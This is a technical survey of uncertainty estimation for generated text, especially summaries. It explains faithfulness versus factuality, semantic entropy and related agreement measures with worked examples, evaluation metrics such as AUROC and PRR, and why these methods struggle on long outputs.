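# Uncertainty estimation for summaries and other long generated text

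## Summaries, faithfulness and what an uncertainty score is for

Uncertainty estimation for generated text assigns a score to a language model's output, where a high score is meant to signal a likely error. A person or program can use this uncertainty score to decide whether to accept the output, check it against outside evidence, send the question to a stronger model or pass it to a human expert. Wang and Zhang (2026) list these among the uses of uncertainty estimation in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on questions with short answers, where the whole answer is right or wrong. Summaries are harder to judge this way because one summary can contain eleven correct statements and one incorrect one.

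A short invented news item shows what can go wrong:

> The Selby Point ferry stopped running on Monday after engineers found a crack in its hull. The operator, Coastline, expects repairs to take three weeks. About 400 people use the crossing each day. Until the ferry returns, a bus will carry passengers round the estuary.

An extractive summary consists of sentences, or parts of sentences, copied from the source:

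> The Selby Point ferry stopped running on Monday after engineers found a crack in its hull. Until the ferry returns, a bus will carry passengers round the estuary.

An abstractive summary puts the content into new words, which is how language models normally summarise:

> A cracked hull has halted the Selby Point ferry, probably for three weeks, and passengers will go round the estuary by free bus.

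The word "free" is a problem because the news item doesn't mention fares. A statement is faithful if the source supports it, even if it is false, and factual if it is true, even if the source doesn't include it. "Free" is therefore unfaithful, and if Coastline does charge nothing for the bus, the abstractive summary is unfaithful but factual. Conversely, if the reporter made a mistake and the crack was in the rudder, what both summaries say about the crack is faithful but false.

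Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided unfaithful content by where it comes from. Intrinsic errors misrepresent material from the source, and later writers usually reserve the term for statements that contradict the source, such as "repairs should take two days". Extrinsic errors add something the source does not support, like the free bus. In the paper's example, one model's summary of a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. Contradictions can be true as well. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is the right year but still an intrinsic error.

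Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary should be penalised for adding true information that is missing from the source. They argued for tolerance, since a good summariser may draw on background knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stricter rule applies in RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Under that rule, even a correct statement counts as an error if the supplied text does not support it.

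Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gave these additions a label of their own. Write D for the document, E for knowledge of the outside world and s for a sentence of the summary. Slightly simplified, their main labels are:

| Label | Condition | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D implies s | The ferry has a cracked hull |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | Repairs should take two days |
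| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | The bus is free, and Coastline's fare list confirms it |
| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it | The bus is free, and no outside source confirms it |

About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues annotated were out-dependent, meaning that readers need outside knowledge to judge whether the source supports them. In one of them, the golfer Jack Nicklaus wins the Masters Tournament, while in the source he wears a green jacket. To call that sentence supported, a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

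"Hallucination" is the usual word for all such errors, but researchers define it differently. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general questions might not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 papers with the word in their titles. Of these, 40% count any factual error as a hallucination, 35% only confident or plausible errors, 21% output that is unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% output that is inconsistent with itself. A published hallucination detector may therefore never have been tested on summaries.

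The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Agnimo and colleagues follow a newer usage, in which extrinsic errors are claims unsupported by the knowledge a model should have learned in training. For summaries, the older sense is the useful one because we can check claims against the source document.

### Sampling and entailment

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output y, the probability of the whole output is a product:

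p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the ferry summary has got as far as "passengers will go round the estuary by", and the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.80, "free" 0.15 and "coach" 0.05. Sampling means drawing the next token at random in these proportions. About 15 in 100 runs that reach this point will continue with "free", and their text will then diverge from the others because each later probability depends on the tokens already written. One prompt can therefore yield different outputs, called samples. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the top one, so repeated runs usually produce the same text.

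To compare samples, a program has to judge whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing. The common tool is an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The model takes an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which covers everything else. The three probabilities sum to one. With the news item as premise, a good entailment model should label "the ferry is out of service" as entailment, "repairs should take two days" as contradiction and "the bus is free" as neutral. Contradiction corresponds to intrinsic errors and neutral to extrinsic ones, though the neutral label covers both true and invented additions.

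Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "A free bus will run" entails "a bus will run", but not the reverse. Wang and Zhang average the two directions to get a single symmetric number. If the model gives entailment a probability of 0.96 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, the average is 0.50. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell that one text contains the other plus a detail, which in a summary may be the error.

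### Uncertainty about a prompt, confidence in an output

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin and Trivedi, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, which people easily confuse. Uncertainty is the spread of the outputs a model might give for a fixed prompt, and is a property of the prompt. Confidence is a property of one particular output. Wang and Zhang write uncertainty as U(x) and confidence as C(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the output.

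If ten samples of the ferry summary agree on everything except the bus, which is free in three of them, U(x) is one number for all ten. C(x, y) can differ between them and should be lower for the three with the free bus. Semantic entropy, which measures how samples spread over groups that share a meaning, is a prompt-level score, as are many other measures of agreement between samples. Such scores can rank prompts by how error-prone their summaries are likely to be, but they can't separate a good summary from a bad one written for the same prompt.

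In practice, the spread of a model's possible outputs gets mixed up with the quality of a single output. The text a user sees often comes from an extra run at low temperature, as Wang and Zhang note, so the score describes the spread of samples that don't include the text the reader wants to know about. Agnimo and colleagues find no generally accepted formal definition of uncertainty for generated text. They treat it as a property of the prompt, then test every score against the quality of one observed response. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but a score could measure the spread perfectly and still do badly on it.

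### How to judge an uncertainty score

The most common measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct item. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives it as a count over pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the error has the higher score) ÷ (number of errors × number of correct items)

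If two faulty summaries have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a faulty summary with a sound one. The faulty summary at 0.9 scores higher than all three sound ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

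AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, but a summary is seldom simply right or wrong. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) accepts graded quality. As Malinin and Gales (2020) describe in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, PRR measures how much the remaining outputs improve as the most uncertain are discarded, and compares that improvement with what a perfect ordering would achieve. Suppose summaries A, B, C and D have qualities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.0, and an uncertainty score ranks them C, D, B, A from most to least uncertain. The score has the two worst summaries, C and D, in the wrong order.

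| Summaries rejected | Mean quality of the rest, by the score | By perfect order | By random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.60 |

The averages stand in for the areas under the three curves. PRR is the score's gain over random order divided by perfect order's gain over random order: (0.775 − 0.60) ÷ (0.825 − 0.60) = 0.78. It is 1 for perfect order and 0 for random order. If a score rejects the best summaries first, its PRR is negative, here as low as −1.15.

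Researchers do not all compute PRR this way. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops once half the outputs have been rejected, on the ground that few real applications could tolerate rejecting more. This gives 0.60 on the four summaries above. In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) start from the least uncertain summary and keep a running total of the shortfalls in quality, which gives 0.63. The summaries and their scores are the same in all three cases, so PRR values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same calculation.

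Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and the share of items that are correct. About 80% of the claims given a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Suppose a program gives five claims a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five more a confidence of 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.15.

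Good calibration does not imply good ranking. Six of those ten claims are right, so a program that gave every claim 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero. But it would be useless for finding the four wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.5, while the program with the calibration error of 0.15 reaches 0.71 if ties count as half. Many agreement measures do not produce probabilities, so someone has to map their scores onto a scale from 0 to 1 before checking their calibration.

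### The label is an estimate too

AUROC, PRR and calibration error all compare each output's score with a label for its quality. The label is usually easy to get when the model answers a question from memory (closed-book) and the answer is one word. For a summary, somebody has to decide whether the source supports each statement, and the out-dependent sentences show how often careful readers could differ. People also disagree somewhat about whether a sentence is clear enough to judge. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences as ambiguous or not, and agreement was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) after two experts had settled the final labels.

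Human labels are expensive, so most studies use a program to label the text instead. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* measures a summary's quality by its AlignScore, the output of a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another. This model is similar to an entailment model, so an uncertainty score that also relies on an entailment model could be rated too highly because it makes the same mistakes as the label. Other studies use a second language model as a judge, but *MCQA-Eval* (2025) points out that the same judge can change its verdict from run to run.

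How much does this matter? Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out the effect of flipping each label at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If one label in ten is wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 shrinks to 0.74, assuming the test set has as many errors as correct items. The loss is larger when errors are rare, because correct items mislabelled as errors then make up a larger share of everything labelled an error. If only one item in ten is an error, the same noise lowers 0.80 to about 0.65. Purely random noise affects every method in the same way, so with enough data it doesn't change their ranking.

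Systematic mistakes in the labels do more harm, because they can favour one method over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) traces one such bias to response length. If the labelling program tends to mark long outputs as wrong, an uncertainty score that merely rises with length will appear to detect errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues also showed that the choice of labelling method can greatly change how a score ranks. On sets of short questions, a score based on the least probable token of the answer finished among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several judges, and in 50% when they picked the labelling method most favourable to the score.

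For summaries, the choice of quality measure can decide whether an uncertainty method seems to work at all. He and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods under 31 automatic measures of summary quality, and the ranking of the methods changed with the measure. In one test, on Llama 2's summaries of emails, a score based on the probability of the whole text had a PRR of 0.21 when the quality measure was ROUGE-L, which counts word overlap with a human-written reference summary. The same score on the same summaries had a PRR of −0.13 when the measure was SummaC, which uses entailment to measure factual consistency. ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness in any case. In tests by Maynez and colleagues, its variants correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at between 0.16 and 0.20, while the entailment probability correlated at 0.43, which is still only moderate.

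But imperfect labels do not always change the result of a comparison. Agnimo and colleagues had two language models separately label each claim in a set of long answers. The second model labelled fewer claims as hallucinations than the first, but it ranked the answers in much the same order of quality, and its labels led to the same conclusions about the uncertainty scores.

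## How agreement between samples measures uncertainty in short answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They tested it on question answering instead of summarisation, partly because they could establish the right answers without expensive human evaluation.

If a model has learned a fact well, it gives one answer most of the probability, so most samples give that answer. If it has learned the fact badly or not at all, it spreads the probability over several plausible answers, and the samples vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Given the same prompt, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that depend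 on something irrelevant, such as the random seed.

Semantic entropy measures how much samples vary in meaning. Comparing them letter by letter would exaggerate the variation, because "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Four samples read "Canberra", two "It is Canberra", three "Sydney" and one "Melbourne".

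The sampling temperature has to be high enough for alternative answers to appear. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5, since higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0. They also took one answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt and used the spread of the samples to predict whether that answer was correct.

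Next, an entailment model sorts the samples into groups, putting two answers together if each entails the other. "Canberra" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself, so the program puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them. It takes the answers one at a time, checks each against one member of each existing group until it finds a match, and opens a new group if there is none. For the ten answers in the order above, this takes 12 comparisons instead of the 45 needed for all pairs. Kuhn and colleagues checked these judgements against 300 hand-labelled generations and found them 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage.

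The program then assigns each group a probability. If token probabilities are available, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group and divides by the total for all groups. Otherwise, it uses the group's share of the samples. In the example, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues found that this variant, called discrete semantic entropy, performs about as well.

The last step computes the entropy of these probabilities, where P(C) is the probability of group C:

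SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. If the program had counted "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" as different answers, the result would have been 1.28.

The formula comes from the 2024 paper and is now the usual one. The 2023 paper averaged −ln P(C) over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.34 for the same three probabilities, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

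### Other measures on the same ten answers

Lexical similarity needs no entailment model. It averages the word overlap of all pairs of samples, usually with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For m samples s₁ to sₘ:

lexical similarity = 2 ÷ (m(m − 1)) × Σ ROUGE-L(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all pairs

Ten of the 45 pairs are identical and score 1. Eight pairs combine "Canberra" with "It is Canberra" and score 0.5, and the rest score 0, so the average is 14/45, or 0.31. A high average means agreement, so the uncertainty score is the negative of the average. Different answers can score higher than two wordings of the correct answer, because "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney" would score 0.67.

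An even simpler measure is the number of meaning groups, which is 3 here. But it requires deciding yes or no whether answers match, and some answers are neither equivalent nor wholly different. Lin and Trivedi's example is "Olympia" and "Greece" as replies to a question about the city whose patron god was Zeus. Their measures start from a matrix W, whose entry wᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j, from 0 to 1. The similarity can be the entailment probability averaged over both directions, one minus the contradiction probability, or the share of words in common. For the ten answers here, a perfect entailment model would make wᵢⱼ equal to 1 when answers i and j have the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

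The degree of an answer is the sum of its row in the matrix, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. It is 6 for each Canberra answer, 3 for each Sydney answer and 1 for Melbourne. The uncertainty score is the average dissimilarity:

U(degree) = 1 − (Σ dᵢ) ÷ m² = 1 − (36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 100 = 0.54

When all entries are 0 or 1, this is the chance that two answers picked at random, with replacement, differ in meaning.

A further measure treats the answers as nodes in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. With D for the matrix that has the degrees on its diagonal and I for the identity matrix, the normalised Laplacian of the network is

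L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate clusters in the network. For the ten answers, three eigenvalues are 0 and seven are 1. The uncertainty score adds up what each eigenvalue λₖ lacks to reach 1:

U(eigenvalues) = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ) = 3

This turns the count of meanings into a continuous quantity. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5, for instance, count as 1.33 meanings.

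Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, so that each answer i becomes a point vᵢ and similar answers lie close together. The score measures how far the points lie from their centre v̄:

U(eccentricity) = √(Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²)

With three eigenvectors, the ten answers give √2, or about 1.41. The table compares them with a second set, in which eight answers are Canberra (two phrased as "It is Canberra"), one is Sydney and one is Melbourne.

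| Measure | Split 6, 3, 1 | Split 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity (high means agreement) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Number of meaning groups | 3 | 3 |
| Degree | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Sum of Laplacian eigenvalues | 3 | 3 |
| Eccentricity | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If all similarities are 0 or 1, the eigenvalue sum and eccentricity depend only on the number of groups. They provide more information than that number only because real entailment models also give values between 0 and 1.

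Degree and eccentricity can also score a single answer. The confidence dᵢ/m is 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Lin and Trivedi found that these answer-level scores typically predicted the correctness of individual answers better than prompt-level scores did.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models, with ten samples per question. On the largest version they ran, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on about 8,000 closed-book questions from the TriviaQA collection. Its AUROC was 0.77 on a similar number of questions from CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. The number of meaning groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model's samples fell into an average of 3.89 groups when its answer was wrong and 1.89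 when it was right. On CoQA, the averages were much closer, at 1.77 and 1.27.

Farquhar and colleagues moved to one-sentence answers, which averaged about 96 characters. Their five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions each. Across 30 combinations of these sets with versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, semantic entropy with ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.790. The mean was 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

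The experiments left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The 0.790 was therefore measured on answers recalled from memory, whereas a model that writes a summary always has the source in its prompt.

Lin and Trivedi drew 20 samples per question and found little difference between degree, eccentricity and the eigenvalue sum. The way they measured similarity between answers mattered more, and entailment worked best. Checking only for contradictions can miss a bad set of answers. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave replies such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle", which are mostly useless but do not contradict one another. With Llama on TriviaQA, answering only the half of the questions with the lowest degree score raised accuracy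 from 62% to about 90%. Drawing just three samples per question still gave a large gain.

Entailment may not always be preferable to contradiction. Agnimo and colleagues, working with Mistral and Llama 2 models, recommend considering contradiction-based measures, including a version of eccentricity, for short answers when only the sampled text is available.

### Later improvements

Ten samples will often miss some of the meanings a model could produce, so the entropy of the observed groups tends to be too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n samples fall into k groups, and f₁ of the groups contain a single sample, the estimated number of meanings is

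kn ÷ (n − f₁) = 3 × 10 ÷ (10 − 1) = 3.33

Their corrected entropy uses the larger of this estimate and the eigenvalue sum, which raises the entropy of the ten answers from 0.90 to 1.06. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the corrected value was closer than the uncorrected one to the semantic entropy of 100 samples. But for finding wrong answers, the estimated number of meanings alone worked at least as well as most of the more complicated scores.

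Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a related problem with dividing by the total probability of the sampled answers. In their example, five answers are sampled to a question about whose coronation a march was written for. The answers account for 80% of the model's probability in one case and 40% in the other, but semantic entropy is the same in both because the division removes the difference. Their own measure treats the missing probability as ignorance about the answer and gives 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second. It also treats "queen elizabeth" as a vaguer answer that includes "queen elizabeth ii", whereas ordinary grouping would treat them as two unrelated meanings. With five samples per question, the measure outperformed seven other methods on short answers, but it needs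 token probabilities.

Semantic entropy also ignores how far apart the groups are. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, drop the groups and score each answer by its similarity f to all the samples, with the closest ones counting most:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(sᵢ, sⱼ) ÷ τ)

The constant τ sets how much more the closest answers count than the rest. An answer that is similar to others lowers the estimated uncertainty even if none of them is exactly equivalent to it. On Llama 3.1's answers to questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages, the AUROC was 0.07 higher than with semantic entropy.

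*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) changes the sampling step to deliberately generate answers that differ in meaning. This method outperformed earlier ones on several sets of free-form questions.

Agreement still carries a signal in newer models. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, drew 20 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They compared the best of three agreement measures with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. They also trained a simple classifier on the agreement scores and on the model's record with the 20 most similar questions in a labelled set. The AUROC values for the largest model were:

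| Question set | Best agreement measure | Model's own estimate | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.769 | 0.632 | 0.782 |
| SciQ (multiple choice, science) | 0.653 | 0.895 | 0.911 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.645 | 0.743 | 0.770 |

Agreement was clearly better than the model's own estimate only on SimpleQA. The classifier was better than both on all four sets, but someone must first label a few thousand answers from the intended task.

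### What the results depend on

These experiments suit agreement measures partly because each answer states one fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is most natural for sentences with a single proposition, and one of their examples shows that even a small difference in detail can cause an error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

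For most of the questions, all correct answers also mean the same thing. Lin and Trivedi mention a question, asked in 2023, about the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. The problem is worse for a request to name any noble gas, because a model that can name them all could spread its samples evenly and look more uncertain than one that can name only helium. McCabe and colleagues built a small test set of questions with many acceptable answers, in one case 722.

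Finally, the texts are short enough for an entailment model to judge whether they are equivalent. The hand-checked accuracies above 90% apply to short answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that even among one-sentence replies, the number of groups rose steeply with length (rank correlation 0.83 on SQuAD). When each of ten samples forms its own group, the discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for every question, so it cannot rank questions by uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that extending the method to summaries would probably require better ways to recognise paraphrases.

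Even when answers are very short, the samples can all agree on a wrong one. If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten samples will give that answer, and the semantic entropy will be 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Every measure described here has this problem, since each compares the samples only with one another. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, and at zero the measures show no uncertainty for any question.

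It is hard to tell from the published scores how many errors are of this kind. The AUROC of 0.790 counts all wrong answers, including consistent ones, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy finds confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle also detect other kinds. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier may simply have been weak.

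## Why agreement measures behave differently on long text

The measures described so far did well on answers of a few words or a single sentence. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested them on biographies that six language models wrote from memory. The average length of these biographies ranged from 206 to 307 words, compared with about two words for an answer to a TriviaQA question. For five of the six models, the number of meaning groups and the eccentricity were at best weakly related to the accuracy of the biographies. In a few cases, uncertainty was slightly higher for more accurate text.

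Six features of long text help to explain the difference. Researchers have measured the effects of some and only argued for others.

### A text can be partly right

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into short statements of one fact each and checked every statement against a knowledge source. The source supported only 58% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies.

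The biographies that Zhang and colleagues collected contained 36 to 52 facts on average, depending on the model. If each of 45 facts has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about one biography in ten will be free of errors. Most texts would then count as wrong if a single error were enough, so researchers usually test a whole-text score against the share of supported facts instead.

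A score can track this share closely without helping a reader find the wrong facts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate low uncertainty with three samples about the actor Chadwick Boseman, which agree on nearly everything and are mostly accurate. One correctly gives his birth year as 1976, but the other two give 1977. The majority is therefore wrong, and the disagreement hardly affects a score that covers dozens of facts.

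A single uncertainty score for a whole text cannot be used to identify which detail is wrong, such as an incorrect year. Scoring smaller units is not straightforward, because, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes, most existing methods do not apply directly to single claims within a long text.

### Few long texts entail each other

For two samples to share a meaning group, each must entail the other, so every claim in either text needs support from the other text. Suppose that each text makes eight claims, and that the other text supports any given claim with probability 0.9, independently of the rest:

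P(one text entails the other) = 0.9⁸ = 0.43

P(each entails the other) = 0.9¹⁶ = 0.19

The chance of a match falls quickly as the texts get longer. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the usual grouping procedure to ten samples, assuming that all comparisons are independent.

| Claims in each text | One direction holds | Both directions hold | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
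| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 9.4 |
| 45 | 0.009 | 0.00008 | 10.0 |

When each of ten samples falls into its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always at its maximum of 2.30. The version that uses token probabilities still varies, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it often reduces to the older entropy over exact wordings, in which case grouping adds nothing.

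Drawing more samples is not a practical remedy, because the entropy measured from n samples cannot exceed ln n nats. Suppose a text has eight independent details, each of which takes its usual form in 90% of samples and one alternative form in the other 10%. Their joint entropy is 8 × 0.325 = 2.60 nats, but ten samples can give at most 2.30. For 45 such details, the joint entropy is 14.6 nats, and reaching that value would take over two million samples.

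Corrections for small samples help only when some samples still match. The species-counting formula that McCabe and colleagues borrowed from ecology divides by the number of samples that share a group with another sample. That number is zero when every sample is in its own group, so in that case they use the eigenvalue sum, which is calculated from graded similarities.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this problem directly and found a strong correlation between length and number of groups, but their answers had at most about 14 words. For paragraphs, the evidence suggests that some samples often still share a group. On the biographies by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the number of groups had a correlation of −0.53 with factuality, which would be impossible if every sample always formed its own group. Real claims are not independent, so complete matches are more common than in the table. An entailment model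 may also classify long texts as equivalent despite small differences.

### Long texts on one subject look alike

Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) ran into this opposite problem in *Embedding Trust*. They wanted to test kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy that uses graded similarities, on answers of about 500 words. The samples overlapped so much in entailment that the calculation became numerically unstable, so they left the method out.

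Two biographies of the same person share a name, a profession, a chronological order and many stock phrases, whether or not their facts agree. Zhang and colleagues argue that older methods therefore find unexpectedly high similarity between all pairs of long samples. Their two examples are the Boseman biographies and three samples about the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen. One Haagensen sample describes a Danish actor born in Copenhagen in 1979. The other two describe a Brazilian, but one gives his birth year as 1983 and the other as 1974. The older measures indicated low uncertainty in both examples.

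Liu and Shu (2026) tested the effect of length more systematically in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, then compared the comments' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The cosine of two embeddings is a common measure of similarity, with a maximum of 1. Between 10 and 150 words, the average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a model not trained for sentence similarity. Of two models that were trained for it, BGE showed a rise from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

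New content may matter more than length itself. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts in several ways and found that embeddings crowded together more when the added sentences brought in new content than when the meaning stayed the same. This is compatible with the Reddit result, since the first 150 words of a comment usually cover more than the first 10. A biography also covers many things.

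A score can still be useful when similarity is high, because AUROC and PRR stay the same if the similarity of every set of samples rises by the same amount. But when lengths differ between prompts, the score partly measures length. Liu and Shu replaced each Reddit comment with a random one of similar length and still reproduced 81% of a reported difference between two political groups. Factual disagreements can also become small compared with harmless variation in wording. The Reddit comments were not repeated samples for one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often these problems occur in uncertainty estimation.

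### Entailment models learned from short pairs

Zhang and colleagues used an entailment model trained on MultiNLI, where most premises and hypotheses are single sentences. They suspected that a premise as long as a 250-word biography limits the model's accuracy.

One study compared two versions of its method. The first checks each sentence of a biography against the whole of another sample. The second checks it against each sentence of that sample separately, which keeps the premises short, and uses the best match. For two texts of ten sentences each, this takes 100 comparisons instead of 10. The second version's scores correlated more strongly with factuality for all six models, but only by 0.01 to 0.03.

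Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter premises, although keeping the best match also changes the score in other ways. Matching single sentences can also miss support that is spread across several sentences. For example, "The ferry stopped on Monday and needs three weeks of repairs" may be supported by two sentences of another sample together, although neither entails it alone. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found sentence-to-sentence matching worse at detecting faulty sentences in biographies. The harm from long premises is therefore plausible, but these comparisons do not isolate it.

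### Samples differ in what they include

Samples can differ without contradicting each other, because writing a long text always involves choosing what to include. Two of the three Boseman samples mention the actor's role as the judge Thurgood Marshall, and the third does not. Similarly, one summary of the ferry news may mention the 400 daily passengers and another may leave them out, and both can be faithful. Such differences rarely arise when the question asks for a single fact.

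When one sample makes a claim that another omits, a good entailment model should label the claim as neutral. A measure based on the probability of entailment then treats the omission as a lack of support, while one based on contradiction ignores it. Either treatment can be wrong, because the other samples may omit the claim because it is unimportant, or because the generating model invented it once and is unlikely to invent it again.

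Estimates of how much samples overlap differ widely, evidently because the count of distinct claims depends on how a program extracts and merges them. Bouchard and colleagues found about three times as many distinct claims in a pooled set of samples as in one response. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted more than 600 distinct claims in a typical set of ten answers, even though their own scoring method divided a single answer into only 25 to 60 segments.

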